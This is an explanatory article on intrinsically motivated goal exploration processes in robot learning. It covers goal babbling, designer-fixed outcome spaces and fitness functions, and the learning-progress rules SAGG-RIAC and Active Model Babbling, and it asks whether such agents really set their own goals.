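# Predefined outcome spaces in goal-exploring AI agents: does choosing a target count as setting a goal?

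## What is a goal exploration process, and what problem was it meant to solve?

An intrinsically motivated goal exploration process (IMGEP) is a learning loop for robots and other artificial agents. The agent picks a target outcome, such as a ball ending up at a certain spot, acts to produce it, records what happened, and uses that record when it later tries for other targets. The approach comes from developmental robotics, a field that borrows ideas from how infants learn. Its main developers are Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Adrien Baranes, Sébastien Forestier and their colleagues at Inria, the French research institute for computer science. They built it to help robots find out what their own bodies can do when they can make only a small number of tries.

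### Learning a body from few trials

An engineer can sometimes work out in advance how a robot's movements will affect the world, for example by using geometry for a rigid arm. Baranes and Oudeyer (2012), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, point out that soft bodies are hard to model and that nobody can anticipate every object a household robot will meet. In these cases the robot has to learn by experiment, and each experiment takes time.

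Each attempt starts from a setting of the policy parameters, the numbers that determine the robot's movement. Baranes and Oudeyer's four-legged robot has 24 of them, which fix how far and how fast its joints swing. The attempt ends in an outcome, a vector of measurements of what happened. For the four-legged robot, this is its position and orientation after a fixed time. A forward model predicts the outcome of a given movement. An inverse model takes a desired outcome and returns a movement that should produce it, so a robot needs an inverse model to do anything on purpose.

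*Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics* (Rolf, Steil and Gienger, 2010) gives two reasons why inverse models are harder to learn than forward models. First, a robot can improve a forward model by making a movement and observing the result, but it can't start from a desired result and observe which movement produces it. Second, many different movements usually produce the same result. A two-jointed arm can put its hand on the same spot with the elbow up or the elbow down, and a learning algorithm that averages the two postures gets a straighter arm whose hand lands somewhere else.

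The obvious way to collect data is to move at random, which roboticists call motor babbling. *Recode*, a programming notebook that works through the subject on simulated arms, shows that this soon stops working as joints are added. The arms are all one metre long, with 2, 7, 20 or 100 joints, and each gets 5,000 tries. That is far too few for exhaustive search, since testing every combination of joint angles on the seven-jointed arm in ten-degree steps would take about 27.5 billion tries. Random commands do rather well on the two-jointed arm, but with 20 or 100 joints, the hand almost never leaves a patch in the middle of the area it could reach.

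The main cause is redundancy, meaning that different movements have the same effect. Only one posture stretches the arm fully forward, while infinitely many fold it so that the hand returns to the base. A random posture is therefore far more likely to be folded, and extra tries mostly repeat effects the robot has already seen. Adding an object such as a ball makes this worse, because every sweep of the arm that misses the ball leaves it where it was.

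Choosing movements more cleverly does not solve this problem by itself. Baranes and Oudeyer give the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push it in ten directions. They were criticising a family of curiosity algorithms, including some Oudeyer had helped develop, in which the robot picks movements according to how much it stands to learn about their consequences. Such a robot can spend a very long time on variations of one push.

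The remedy is to pick an outcome first and then look for a movement that produces it, which Rolf, Steil and Gienger call goal babbling. If the targets are spread evenly over the possible outcomes, rare outcomes are targeted as often as common ones, so the robot explores more outside the crowded middle. With the same 5,000 tries, the arms in *Recode* covered much more of their reach, though the two longest still missed part of it. The 20-jointed arm, for instance, had a loop in it, and small changes in posture tightened the loop instead of undoing it.

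### The loop, step by step

For example, a robot arm might be at a table with a ball in front of it. The outcome is the ball's final position, in centimetres from where it started, so (30, 0) means 30 cm to the right. The robot begins with three random attempts. The first misses the ball, which stays at (0, 0). The second pushes it to (5, 20), and the third to (12, −4). These numbers are made up, but the procedure is the simple version that *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2022) uses for exploration.

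1. **Sample a goal.** The robot draws the target (30, 0).
2. **Retrieve the nearest past attempt.** The three stored outcomes lie about 30, 32 and 18 cm from the target, so the robot takes the policy parameters of the third attempt.
3. **Vary it.** The robot adds small random changes to those parameters. Without this step it could only repeat itself.
4. **Act and observe.** This time the hand slips over the ball and drags it back to the left, where it stops at (−15, 2).
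5. **Record.** The robot stores the new parameters together with the new outcome, and notes that it missed the target by 45 cm.

As an attempt at (30, 0), this push is worse than leaving the ball alone. But the stored pair of movement and outcome is accurate whatever the target was. Suppose the robot later draws the target (−20, 0). Before the failed push, its best starting point would have been the attempt that missed the ball, which left the ball 20 cm from this target. Now it has a movement that brings the ball within about 5 cm. Forestier and colleagues use the same case, a push to the right that sends the object left, to explain why goal exploration learns so much from each trial.

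This reuse assumes that the agent can work out how well any past attempt would have met any goal. For ball positions this is trivial, because the agent only has to measure a distance.

The variation in step 3 can be more or less careful. Forestier and colleagues were interested in tool use, where a random change early in a movement often prevents the hand from grasping the tool and wastes the rest of the attempt. Their program therefore checks when the target object began to move in the earlier attempt, keeps everything before that moment, and changes only what comes after.

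The full architecture runs a second loop alongside this one. The exploration loop can rely on a quick search through memory because breadth matters more than precision there. The second loop uses the same records to train a slower, more accurate model, which can later be used to produce a requested outcome as exactly as possible.

### Goals and fitness functions

In the ball example a goal looks like a point on the table. Strictly, the point is only half of it. The other half is a fitness function, which scores how well an attempt met the goal. With $g$ for the target and $o_\tau$ for the outcome of attempt $\tau$, the usual choice is

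$$f_g(\tau) = -\lVert g - o_\tau \rVert,$$

the negative distance between the two, so that a perfect hit scores zero and every miss scores less. A goal in an IMGEP is the parameter vector $g$ together with the function it selects. Forestier and colleagues keep this definition general on purpose. A fitness function can also reward an agent for moving as fast as possible, or for moving as fast as possible while its legs keep to a certain pattern, or for making a ball follow a target without getting too close to the walls.

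In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) derive nearly the same pair from psychology. They start with Andrew Elliot and James Fryer's definition of a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism "is committed to approach or avoid". They treat the representation as a compact code for the goal, and approaching the goal as maximising a function that measures progress towards it. Commitment means only that the current goal influences what the agent does.

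*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) notes that models in this family tend to assume that a reward function is enough to define any goal. This assumption is harmless when the goal is a position for a ball, but less obviously so when it is something a person might spend years working out.

### Intrinsic motivation and the word "autotelic"

The "intrinsically motivated" in the name also comes from psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci defined intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan start from that definition and warn against reading "intrinsic" as "internal". A child who does homework for fun is intrinsically motivated. A child who does it to escape punishment has an external motive, and one who does it to get a dream job has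 an internal motive, but both motives are extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else.

Oudeyer and Kaplan thought that defining intrinsic motivation by fun could be circular, and fun is also hard to program. They preferred an idea from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. As they read him, a motive is intrinsic if a situation's interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. A drive to seek surprises of any kind is intrinsic by this definition, unlike a drive to find food. In a goal exploration process, the comparison is between the outcome the agent aimed for and the one it got.

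The developers call their systems autotelic agents, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). They took the word from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied painters, rock climbers and surgeons absorbed in difficult work. His book *Flow*, as quoted on the blog Open Thinkering (2009), describes an autotelic activity as one that people do "simply because the doing itself is the reward". Csikszentmihalyi argued that this happens when the challenge matches the person's skill. Too much challenge causes anxiety and too little causes boredom, so a person who keeps improving has to keep looking for something harder. In *The Architecture of Flow*, Steels describes attempts to build artificial agents on that principle.

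Csikszentmihalyi uses "autotelic" to describe an activity in terms of why someone does it. Colas and colleagues apply the word to agents that "represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals", which adds a claim about where the goals come from. If a climber loves a route that somebody else chose, the climb is autotelic in the older sense, even though the climber did not set the goal.

### From prediction to control

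Colas and colleagues divide artificial intrinsic motivations into two families. Knowledge-based motivations concern prediction. The agent earns an internal reward, for example, for encountering something it did not expect or for getting better at predicting it. Competence-based motivations concern control and give the agent rewards related to achieving goals it generated itself. An agent can predict something without controlling it, as when a robot learns to predict perfectly the swing of a pendulum behind glass. IMGEPs are competence-based, but the research began with knowledge-based motivations.

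In the mid-2000s, several artificial curiosity systems sent a robot wherever its predictions were worst. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that such a robot might run into a wall over and over because it cannot predict how it will bounce. Their own system rewarded learning progress, the rate at which prediction errors shrink, so a robot would earn no reward for repeating bounces it could not learn to predict. When they placed a robot on a baby's play mat with some objects, it first spent its time on situations that were easy to learn, then moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where there was nothing to learn.

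This robot was still choosing movements. It needed a fair number of samples from each region of movements to compare one with another, and Baranes and Oudeyer estimated that such methods have a practical limit of about nine or ten control dimensions. Oudeyer and Kaplan had by then described an alternative in theory, in which a system sets itself goals on a slow time scale, picks actions on a faster one, and is rewarded according to how its competence at the goals develops. They wrote that such models seemed "very limitedly explored".

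Rolf, Steil and Gienger showed in 2010 how much goals can help in learning inverse models. Their program directed simulated robots to move their hands in straight lines between targets. It gave a sample less weight, or none, when the hand veered from the intended direction or the joints moved but the hand did not. This weighting dealt with the elbow-up, elbow-down problem, and it only works with goals, because the program needs an intended direction to detect veering. An arm with 50 joints learned to control the height of its hand to within about 2 cm.

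The choice of targets played a much smaller part in their work. When the task involved only height, the arm followed the same line of targets in every round of training. For positions in two or three dimensions, the program drew targets at random from a fixed set. (Baranes and Oudeyer later described the targets as coming in a preset order, which is true only of the height task.) Nothing the robot learned affected the selection, although Rolf and colleagues allowed that "a higher cognitive mechanism" might eventually take over the selection.

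*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration for Active Motor Learning in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2010), published the same year, introduced a mechanism that does let learning affect the selection, called SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity). It applies the idea of learning progress to goals instead of predictions, so the robot tends to pick targets in regions where its competence has recently been changing. The longer 2012 paper tested it on a highly redundant arm, on the four-legged robot, and on an arm handling a fishing rod with a flexible line. The robots learned more efficiently when they chose goals this way than when they chose them at random.

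Forestier and colleagues generalized the approach and named it IMGEP in a paper first released in 2017, with a journal version in 2022. Colas and colleagues have since extended the label to agents that learn by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error from rewards. They contrast these agents with externally motivated ones, which may use the same learning algorithm but get their goals from outside. They add that moving the goal generator inside an externally motivated agent can often make it autotelic.

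That last remark shows that the word "own" in "their own goals" is unclear. In the ball example, the robot decided which point to aim for, such as (30, 0), and when to try it. But an engineer had decided that outcomes would be final positions of the ball, that every goal would be one of those positions, and that distance would measure success. Does the robot set its own goals, or does it pick from goals that its designer has already set?

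## What does the designer fix before the agent starts?

The engineer in the ball example had to make only a few decisions. A working system requires many more, and each rules out some goals before the agent moves.

### The parts of an outcome space

The decision with the largest effect is what to measure. Baranes and Oudeyer gave one of their simulated robots a fishing rod with a flexible line. To cast, the robot turns its arm's four joints at chosen speeds for two seconds and then stops abruptly. If the float touches the water, the program records the two coordinates of the spot. If it doesn't, the program discards the trial. The program also tracks the float's height to detect the landing, but doesn't include it in the outcome. The robot can therefore aim for any spot on the water, but it can't aim for a high cast or a gentle landing, even if it often produces one.

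The timing of the measurement also matters. In one of Forestier and colleagues' experiments, the joysticks spring back to the centre when the robot lets go, so their final position is the same whether or not the robot has touched them. The experimenters therefore recorded each object's position at several moments during the movement. If they had recorded only final positions, as they did elsewhere, the robot could not have aimed to push a joystick left instead of right.

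Recording more moments adds dimensions, which make learning progress harder to estimate. An agent estimates its progress by comparing attempts at neighbouring goals, and neighbours become scarce as the number of dimensions grows. If a designer cuts each dimension into ten intervals, a two-dimensional space has 100 cells and a 31-dimensional one has $10^{31}$. Baranes and Oudeyer's robots had outcome spaces of two or three dimensions, and they warned that measuring competence progress would become impractical if the number grew too high. A designer who wants the agent to learn in a reasonable time therefore has a reason to leave some dimensions out.

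The agent also needs a distance measure, which determines which failures count as close. For a simulated arm, Baranes and Oudeyer divided the distance that remained at the end of an attempt by the distance at the start:

$$C = -\frac{D(y_g, y_f)}{D(y_{start}, y_g)}$$

Here $y_g$ is the goal, $y_{start}$ is where the hand started and $y_f$ is where it finished. Covering half the distance to the goal scores −0.5, whether the goal was near or far. A hand that finishes farther from the goal than it started scores −1, no matter how much farther.

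Baranes and Oudeyer needed a distance that combined their four-legged robot's position and orientation, which have no unit in common, so they rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1. Positions ran from −45 to 45 and angles from −2π to 2π, so being one unit away from the target counts as much as facing about eight degrees in the wrong direction. The robot cannot change this weighting, even if its heading later turns out to matter more than its position.

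A tolerance sets how close to the target an attempt must end to be good enough. In Baranes and Oudeyer's general scheme, any attempt that ends within the tolerance gets the maximum score of zero, so the robot gains nothing by being more precise. Colas and colleagues describe an all-or-nothing version, used by many reinforcement-learning agents, in which the reward is 1 within a preset distance of the target and 0 everywhere else. An agent that misses can't tell from this reward how close it came.

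Finally, a designer can divide the space into objects. Forestier and colleagues did this in what they call a modular goal space. The outcome of an attempt still describes every object, so the outcome space is the product of the spaces $\mathcal{O}_k$ for the individual objects. The goal space is only a union:

$$\mathcal{O} = \prod_k \mathcal{O}_k, \qquad \mathcal{G} = \bigcup_k \mathcal{G}_k$$

The agent picks one object and then a target for that object alone, so it can't aim to put two toys in two places at once.

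Forestier and colleagues also tested a flat goal space for comparison, in which each goal specifies every variable. A flat goal can involve two toys, but in their simulation with 15 objects, it must also specify where the other 13 end up, including a cat and a dog that move on their own. Modular agents explored far more than flat ones, but neither kind could adopt a goal such as putting two toys side by side, no matter where.

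### Given bounds and discovered limits

Bounds set the range from which the agent can draw targets, and they can be much wider than what the agent can achieve. Baranes and Oudeyer's simulated arm has 15 joints and is 50 units long. In one experiment its targets came from a rectangle that ran from 0 to 150 on one axis and from −150 to 150 on the other, with the base of the arm at (0, 0). The area of the rectangle is 150 × 300 = 45,000 square units. The part within reach is a half-disc with a radius of 50:

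$$\tfrac{1}{2}\pi \cdot 50^2 \approx 3{,}927$$

That is about 9% of the rectangle, so if the robot drew targets at random, more than nine in ten would be impossible.

The designers gave the robot the rectangle but not the half-disc, which it had to discover from its own attempts by finding where its competence stayed low and stopped changing. With the four-legged robot, even the designers didn't know the limits. They chose a range they expected to be larger than the robot could cover, and learned only after many trials that it was more than 25 times too large.

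If the designer sets the bounds too wide, the robot mostly just wastes attempts. Forestier and colleagues, in the 2017 version of their paper, imagine a robot that draws the goal of moving a ball by (100, 100) when the ball can move only within a 10-by-10 square. The robot will fail, but it may still learn something about other goals from the attempt. Bounds that are too narrow permanently exclude some goals. The arm's rectangle starts at zero, so no target lies behind the base, and the robot would never aim there even if its joints let it reach that far back.

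A designer can make the outcome space much larger than the area the robot can reach, but only up to a point. Baranes and Oudeyer also tried a rectangle of 50 by 100, about 79% of which was within reach, and remarked that this almost gave the robot the limits of its reach. In a rectangle of 500 by 1,000, only 0.8% was within reach. Their method still worked there but struggled in larger spaces, and they concluded that a human supervisor was "still necessary to define a set of (even very approximate) limits". When they moved to a physical arm with eight joints, a camera above it set the limits. The robot could aim for any point on the surface within the camera's view, an area more than three times as large as the one it could reach.

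The reachable set also depends partly on the design. The fishing robot can only make casts that drive each joint towards a constant speed, and a more flexible program might send the float to other places. Baranes and Oudeyer make a similar point about obstacles. Their simulated arm always headed straight for its goal, so it could not have reached around anything in its way. With a better planning method, the same arm could have reached more of the space.

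### Three spaces for learning to use tools

Forestier and colleagues built three environments for their 2022 paper in which an agent has to master one object before it can move another.

The simplest environment is a two-dimensional simulation of an arm with three joints and a gripper. The arm can pick up either of two sticks, one tipped with a magnet and the other with Velcro, and use it to drag toys that the hand can't reach. The outcome covers 15 objects: the hand, the two sticks, six toys, the cat and the dog, and four squares that never move. Only one magnetic toy and one Velcro toy are within reach of the sticks, which leaves ten objects that the agent can't affect.

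Three numbers describe the hand (its two coordinates and whether the gripper is open), and two describe each of the other objects. Final positions therefore form a 31-dimensional space, and positions at five moments form a 155-dimensional one. The program represents each stick by the position of its tip and doesn't measure its angle, so the agent can try to put the tip in a certain place but can't try to leave the stick pointing in a certain direction.

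The second environment, Minecraft Mountain Cart, is a scene in the video game Minecraft. The agent has ten seconds to act in an arena with water holes it can't escape. It may find a shovel, which is useless, or a pickaxe, which can break the diamond blocks between the agent and a cart on rails. The outcome's 18 dimensions record the final positions of the agent, the two tools, the cart and three objects that the agent can't influence, and whether each of five blocks is still intact.

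To get the cart up the slope at either end of the track, the agent has to run alongside and keep pushing until the cart is going fast enough. But the outcome doesn't include the cart's speed, so the agent can aim for the cart to finish in a certain position, possibly high on a slope, but not for it to go fast.

The third environment is physical. A humanoid torso sits in front of two joysticks and moves its left arm, which has a hook at the end. The right joystick moves a toy robot, which can push a tennis ball around a sloping arena, while the left joystick controls nothing. When the ball goes fast enough, it lights up a ring of lamps, and when it touches the edge, it sets off a sound whose pitch depends on the ball's position.

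The outcome records the trajectories of 15 objects (counting light and sound) in 310 dimensions. The robot can't control eight of the 15, including a red button it can't reach and its own right hand, which the experimenters had disabled. The program calculates the sound's pitch from the ball's movement, so it doesn't register other noises. If the hook knocks against a joystick, the robot can aim to repeat the joystick's movement but not the noise.

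Time limits also exclude some goals. In the two-dimensional simulation, each attempt lasts 50 steps, and then the program puts everything back where it started. An agent therefore can't pursue a goal that takes several attempts, such as moving the toys one by one into a corner.

### Goals that are not target points

A fitness function can also score speed or other qualities of a movement. Whatever it scores, a goal exploration agent needs the function itself, because it has to rescore old attempts whenever it draws a new goal. Its designer must therefore supply some way of building fitness functions. Colas and colleagues point out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, receives rewards without access to the function that produces them.

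The 2017 version of Forestier and colleagues' paper illustrates this with a wheeled robot that pushes a ball around a walled area. The robot takes three measurements of each attempt: how far and in which direction the ball moved ($d_1$), the smallest distance to the walls ($d_2$) and the energy used ($d_3$). A goal has the parameters $(d_g, \alpha, \beta)$, and its reward function is

$$R_g = \alpha e^{-\lVert d_g - d_1\rVert^2} + \beta d_2 + (1-\alpha-\beta)e^{-d_3^2}.$$

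The first term rewards the robot for moving the ball by the desired amount $d_g$, the second for keeping away from the walls and the third for saving energy. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each term counts.

Suppose $d_g$ is (1, 1) and the robot has made two attempts. In one, it moved the ball by (1, 1), came within 0.2 units of a wall and used one unit of energy. In the other, it stayed still, two units from the nearest wall. The table shows how four goals would score these attempts.

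| Goal | Score for pushing | Score for staying still |
|---|---:|---:|
| Move the ball (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Avoid the walls (α = 0, β = 1) | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Move the ball and save energy equally (α = 0.5, β = 0) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Mostly save energy (α = 0.2, β = 0) | 0.49 | 0.83 |

The target movement is the same in every row, but the better attempt differs. An agent that draws α and β along with the target chooses how much effort a result is worth, as well as where the ball should go. But the designer still wrote the three terms, and no choice of weights would reward the robot for making the ball travel in a curve.

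The 2022 version describes a more general set of tools. The agent has a list of features $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ that it can compute from an attempt $\tau$, and operators that turn features into fitness functions. Forestier and colleagues give four examples:

- **Maximise a feature.** The fitness is $\varphi_g(\tau)$, and the goal parameter only says which feature to maximise, such as speed or the number of objects collected.
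- **Match a target.** This is the distance formula from the ball example, applied to any features the agent can compute.
- **Maximise one feature within a constraint.** The fitness is $\varphi_i(\tau)$ if another feature $\varphi_j(\tau)$ falls in a chosen region, and zero otherwise. If the goal is to run fast with a certain leg pattern, a very fast run with the wrong pattern scores nothing.
- **Switch between functions.** The fitness is $f_{g_1}(\tau)$ if $f_{g_2}(\tau) < f_{g_3}(\tau)$, and $f_{g_4}(\tau)$ otherwise. An agent could use this to score a ball on how well it follows a target, unless it gets too close to a wall.

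A function built by switching can become part of another switch, so a short list of features can yield an enormous number of goals. Every goal is still a function of features on the list, though. An agent that doesn't measure the cart's speed can't build a goal about speed unless its other measurements contain enough information to work the speed out.

A goal can also be a condition that an attempt either meets or doesn't. Colas and colleagues mention agents with goals in ordinary language, such as "grow any blue object" and "Open the yellow door after you open a purple door". Distance to a single final state would be a poor measure of success for either goal, because many final states would satisfy the first and the second depends on the order of events. The designer influences these goals through the sentences available to the agent and the way it learns to judge whether a sentence is true.

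In their experiments, Forestier and colleagues used only goals of matching a target, such as a position or a trajectory. The modular agents aimed for a target for one object at a time, while the flat agents aimed for a combined target for all the objects.

### Who supplies the goal space?

The developers have described their role in different ways. In the 2017 version, Forestier and colleagues say that in their robot experiments "the representation of goal spaces is provided by the engineer". They add in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the engineer provides mathematical operators, which the machine uses to generate reward functions from its measurements.

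The 2022 version is less clear about what the designer fixes. According to Forestier and colleagues, an agent may receive its features or learn them. The operators were predefined in their experiments and in earlier work, although an agent could in principle learn those too. When discussing limitations, they acknowledge that their agents started with a perceptual system that could already track objects and with "handcrafted modular spaces of representations to encode goals". But elsewhere they write that "the goal spaces are generated autonomously from the sensory spaces", without any "expert knowledge".

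These statements are compatible if "autonomously" refers to one narrow step. Once the program has a feature space for an object, it can turn every point in that space into a goal by applying the distance formula. Nobody has to write the goals one by one, which would be impossible in a continuous space. But the designer chose the formula and, in these experiments, the features.

The remark about expert knowledge is also true in a limited sense. The agents were not told which objects were useful or in what order to try them, and the experimenters deliberately included objects that could only distract them. In a control condition, agents followed a sequence of objects that the experimenters had worked out by hand. Still, dividing a scene into a hand, two joysticks, a toy robot and a ball takes some knowledge of how the scene works. The 2017 wording describes more accurately who made these goal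 spaces.

The 2022 paper by Forestier and colleagues gives pseudocode for a general algorithm and for the modular algorithm used in their experiments. In the general algorithm, the slower of the two loops includes a step that updates the goal space using the agent's records, so an agent built on it could revise what it is able to aim for. The modular algorithm's slower loop only improves the agent's ability to reach goals, so the agents in the experiments kept the goal spaces they started with. Forestier and colleagues cite other work in which agents learned their goal spaces from images.

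Baranes and Oudeyer had explicitly assumed that an engineer would design the task space by hand, including its variables, and thought this reasonable for many practical problems in robotics. For a robot that had to develop without such help, they suggested another level of choice. The robot would first choose a task space from many candidates, then a goal within it, and then the actions to reach that goal. The robot would decide more, but somebody would still have to write the procedure that generates the candidates.

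### What remains for the agent to learn

Colas and colleagues provide a way to sort these decisions. They list four things that an agent would have to learn about goals, apart from how to achieve them. Baranes and Oudeyer's arm, with its rectangle of 45,000 square units, can serve as an example:

1. **How to represent a goal.** The agent needs a compact code for each goal. For the arm, this is a pair of coordinates, which the designers chose.
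2. **Which goals are possible choices.** Colas and colleagues call this the support of the goal distribution. For the arm, it is the rectangle, which the designers also chose.
3. **How often to sample each goal.** The arm learns this from its own changes in competence.
4. **How to measure achievement.** The arm uses a score based on distance, again chosen by the designers.

Colas and colleagues write that "only a few architectures" tackle all four problems. What they call simple autotelic agents, like the arm, solve only the sampling problem and are given solutions to the other three.

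Removing the bounds would not change this much. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* points out that most current agents have predefined goal representations, whether their goal space is bounded, like a list of instructions, or unbounded, like the space of all possible visual inputs. Such agents can rarely reshape their representations or form new abstractions. An agent that can aim for any image has far more possible goals than the arm, but the designer has still decided that its goals will be images.

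Colas and colleagues nevertheless apply the word "autotelic" to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, although their fuller definition also requires the agent to represent and generate them. One of their examples is Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program that receives both external rewards from its task and internal rewards for exploring. At the start of each training episode, it selects a number that determines the weight of each kind of reward.

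The Agent57 paper does not describe this number as a goal. Colas and colleagues argue that one can see it as a goal, since it determines what the program tries to maximise. If the mechanism that selects the number counts as part of the agent, Agent57 is autotelic by their definition, without any change to its code.

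## How does the agent decide which target to pursue, and when?

The simulated arm decides for itself how often to aim at each part of its rectangle. Its selection rule, SAGG-RIAC, directs most attempts to the parts where competence is changing. Later systems use the same basic idea to choose among objects or sentences.

### Interest as a change in competence

After each attempt, the program scores the arm's competence at that goal, from −1 if the hand got no closer to 0 if it hit the target. It also divides the rectangle into regions and compares recent scores within each one. Baranes and Oudeyer call the result the region's interest. If the program looks at the last $\zeta$ goals attempted in a region, and $\Gamma$ is the competence score for one goal, then

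$$\text{interest} = \frac{\left|\sum_{\text{older half}} \Gamma \; - \sum_{\text{newer half}} \Gamma\right|}{\zeta}.$$

Suppose that the window is six attempts long and there are three regions:

| Region | Last six scores, oldest first | Interest | Chance of selection by interest |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Improving | −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| Flat | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0% |
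| Declining | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.15 | 37.5% |

In the improving region, the older scores add up to −2.4 and the newer ones to −0.9. The difference is 1.5, and dividing by six gives 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.9 / 6 = 0.15 for the declining region.

To turn interest into a chance of selection, the program subtracts the lowest interest of any region from all of them and then takes proportions:

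$$P_n = \frac{\text{interest}_n - \min_i(\text{interest}_i)}{\sum_i \left(\text{interest}_i - \min_k(\text{interest}_k)\right)}$$

The lowest interest in the table is zero, so the improving region's chance of being chosen is 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%. If the flat region had an interest of 0.05 instead, its chance would still be zero. This method never picks a target in the least interesting region, even if the arm is slowly improving there.

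The formula would also give six scores of 0 the same interest as six scores of −1, so interest falls both in regions the arm has mastered and in regions it can't reach.

The declining region gets more than a third of the selections because the formula uses the absolute value of the change. Using the signed change, the region's interest would be −0.15, and the arm would stay away from a skill it was losing. Baranes and Oudeyer wanted a robot whose body breaks or whose environment changes to at least check whether it could recover the skill. If it can, the region stays interesting while its scores rise. Interest fades once the scores level off, whether the robot has recovered the skill or settled at a lower level.

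### Where the regions come from

A robot can only find out how interesting a region is by trying goals there, so a rule that always followed interest could overlook a region that had become learnable. SAGG-RIAC therefore mixes three ways of choosing a target, typically in these proportions:

- In 70% of cases, the program selects a region by interest and draws a target uniformly at random inside it.
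- In 20% of cases, it draws a target uniformly from the whole space.
- In 10% of cases, it selects a region by interest and sets a target close to the goal where the robot has scored worst.

If the three regions in the table are the same size, the improving region gets about 56.7% of all targets, the declining one 36.7% and the flat one 6.7%. The flat region's share comes entirely from the uniform draws.

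The program also has to create the regions. It starts with a single one, the whole space, and splits any region in which the robot has attempted a set number of goals (50 in one experiment with the arm). To make a split, it generates several random cuts, each at some value along one dimension, and keeps the one with the highest

$$n_1 \times n_2 \times |\text{interest}_1 - \text{interest}_2|,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of attempted goals on the two sides. The formula favours cuts that separate interesting areas from dull ones, but also cuts that leave enough goals on both sides to judge them. For example, a cut that divides 50 goals into 25 and 25, with a difference in interest of 0.1, scores 62.5. A cut into 5 and 45 with twice the difference scores only 45.

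Baranes and Oudeyer plotted the targets that a 15-jointed arm chose over a run of 30,000 small movements. At first, most of them lay near the hand's resting position. Then, for a while, the arm aimed almost entirely at places it could not reach. Imprecise early cuts had left slivers of reachable space at the edges of large unreachable regions. These regions began with good average scores, which fell as the arm tried and failed to reach the rest of them. The formula counts a fall as much as a rise, so these failures led the arm to aim there more often.

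The detour helped the program separate reachable from unreachable space, and for most of the remaining run it chose targets within the arm's reach. The targets spread outwards from the arm's resting position and later shifted towards its base, as the program gave lower interest ratings to places it had already mastered.

This gradual spread also depends on two additions to the basic rule. The program sets and scores subgoals along the line to each target, and it counts every position the hand passes through as a goal reached with the highest competence. Both additions produce many more scores around places the hand has already been, so the program divides those areas into regions first, and the next interesting region tends to be nearby.

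### Choosing an object, then a target

Forestier and colleagues developed Active Model Babbling (AMB) to choose targets in modular goal spaces, where each object has its own set of targets. The agent first uses learning progress to choose an object, such as a stick. It then draws a target for that object at random, such as a spot where the tip of the stick should end up. Unlike SAGG-RIAC, AMB does not favor any of an object's targets over the others.

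The first step is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying them out and using the best one. In AMB, the machines are the objects and the reward is progress, which changes as the agent learns.

In 80% of attempts, the agent explores, varying its best past movement at random, and doesn't update its progress estimates. In the other 20%, it leaves out the variation and does what it currently thinks will work best. It then compares the result $\tau$ with $\tau'$, the result it got when it last tried the most similar goal under similar conditions. Its progress on goal $g$ is the difference in fitness:

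$$r = f_g(\tau) - f_g(\tau')$$

If an earlier push left a ball 18 cm from the current target and a new push leaves it 5 cm away, the progress is 13 cm. The agent keeps a running average of progress for each object. One time in five, it picks an object at random. Otherwise, in the two simulated environments, it picks each object with a probability proportional to that object's average progress.

The physical robot used a different formula, in which an object with average progress $\bar r_k$ gets a weight of $\exp(\bar r_k / \sum_j \bar r_j)$ if the average is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the choice of object more even than proportional selection would. If three objects have averages of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, their probabilities are about 39%, 30.5% and 30.5%, instead of 50%, 25% and 25%.

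AMB's progress formula has no absolute value. If the physical robot's results with a joystick got worse on average, the joystick's weight would drop to zero and the robot would return to it only through random choices. SAGG-RIAC would instead choose the joystick more often. AMB agents may have less need for this response to declining results, because they keep a record of every attempt and don't overwrite old skills when they learn new ones, but old records would help little if the joystick itself had changed.

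Forestier and colleagues also ran a control version, Random Model Babbling (RMB), which chooses both the object and the target at random. In their two-dimensional simulation, the agent can't affect ten of the 15 objects, so an RMB agent spends two-thirds of its attempts on objects it can't affect. An AMB agent that detects no progress on those ten chooses them only through its random picks, in about 13% of attempts.

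### An order without a schedule

AMB does not require the agent to master its hand before it tries to use a stick. Forestier and colleagues plotted the average progress on each object for two agents in each of their three environments, and within each environment progress rose in much the same order for both agents. In the two-dimensional simulation, it rose first for the hand, then for the sticks, and then for the toys the sticks can move. The physical robots went from the hand to the joysticks, then to the toy robot and the ball, and some went on to the light and sound.

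The order results from accidents. At the start, the simulated agent manages to move only its hand, so only the hand shows progress. About 1.5% of its attempts to move the hand also happen to move the magnetic stick, while almost none move a toy. The agent then has a record of a movement that moves the stick, which it can improve on the next time it randomly chooses the stick. The stick's average progress goes up, and the agent chooses it more often.

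Later, about 93% of the attempts aimed at the stick move it, and about 0.1% also move the magnetic toy. Those few movements of the toy are enough to start the same process for it. Meanwhile, the agent has learned to put its hand almost anywhere it can reach, so its progress with the hand slows.

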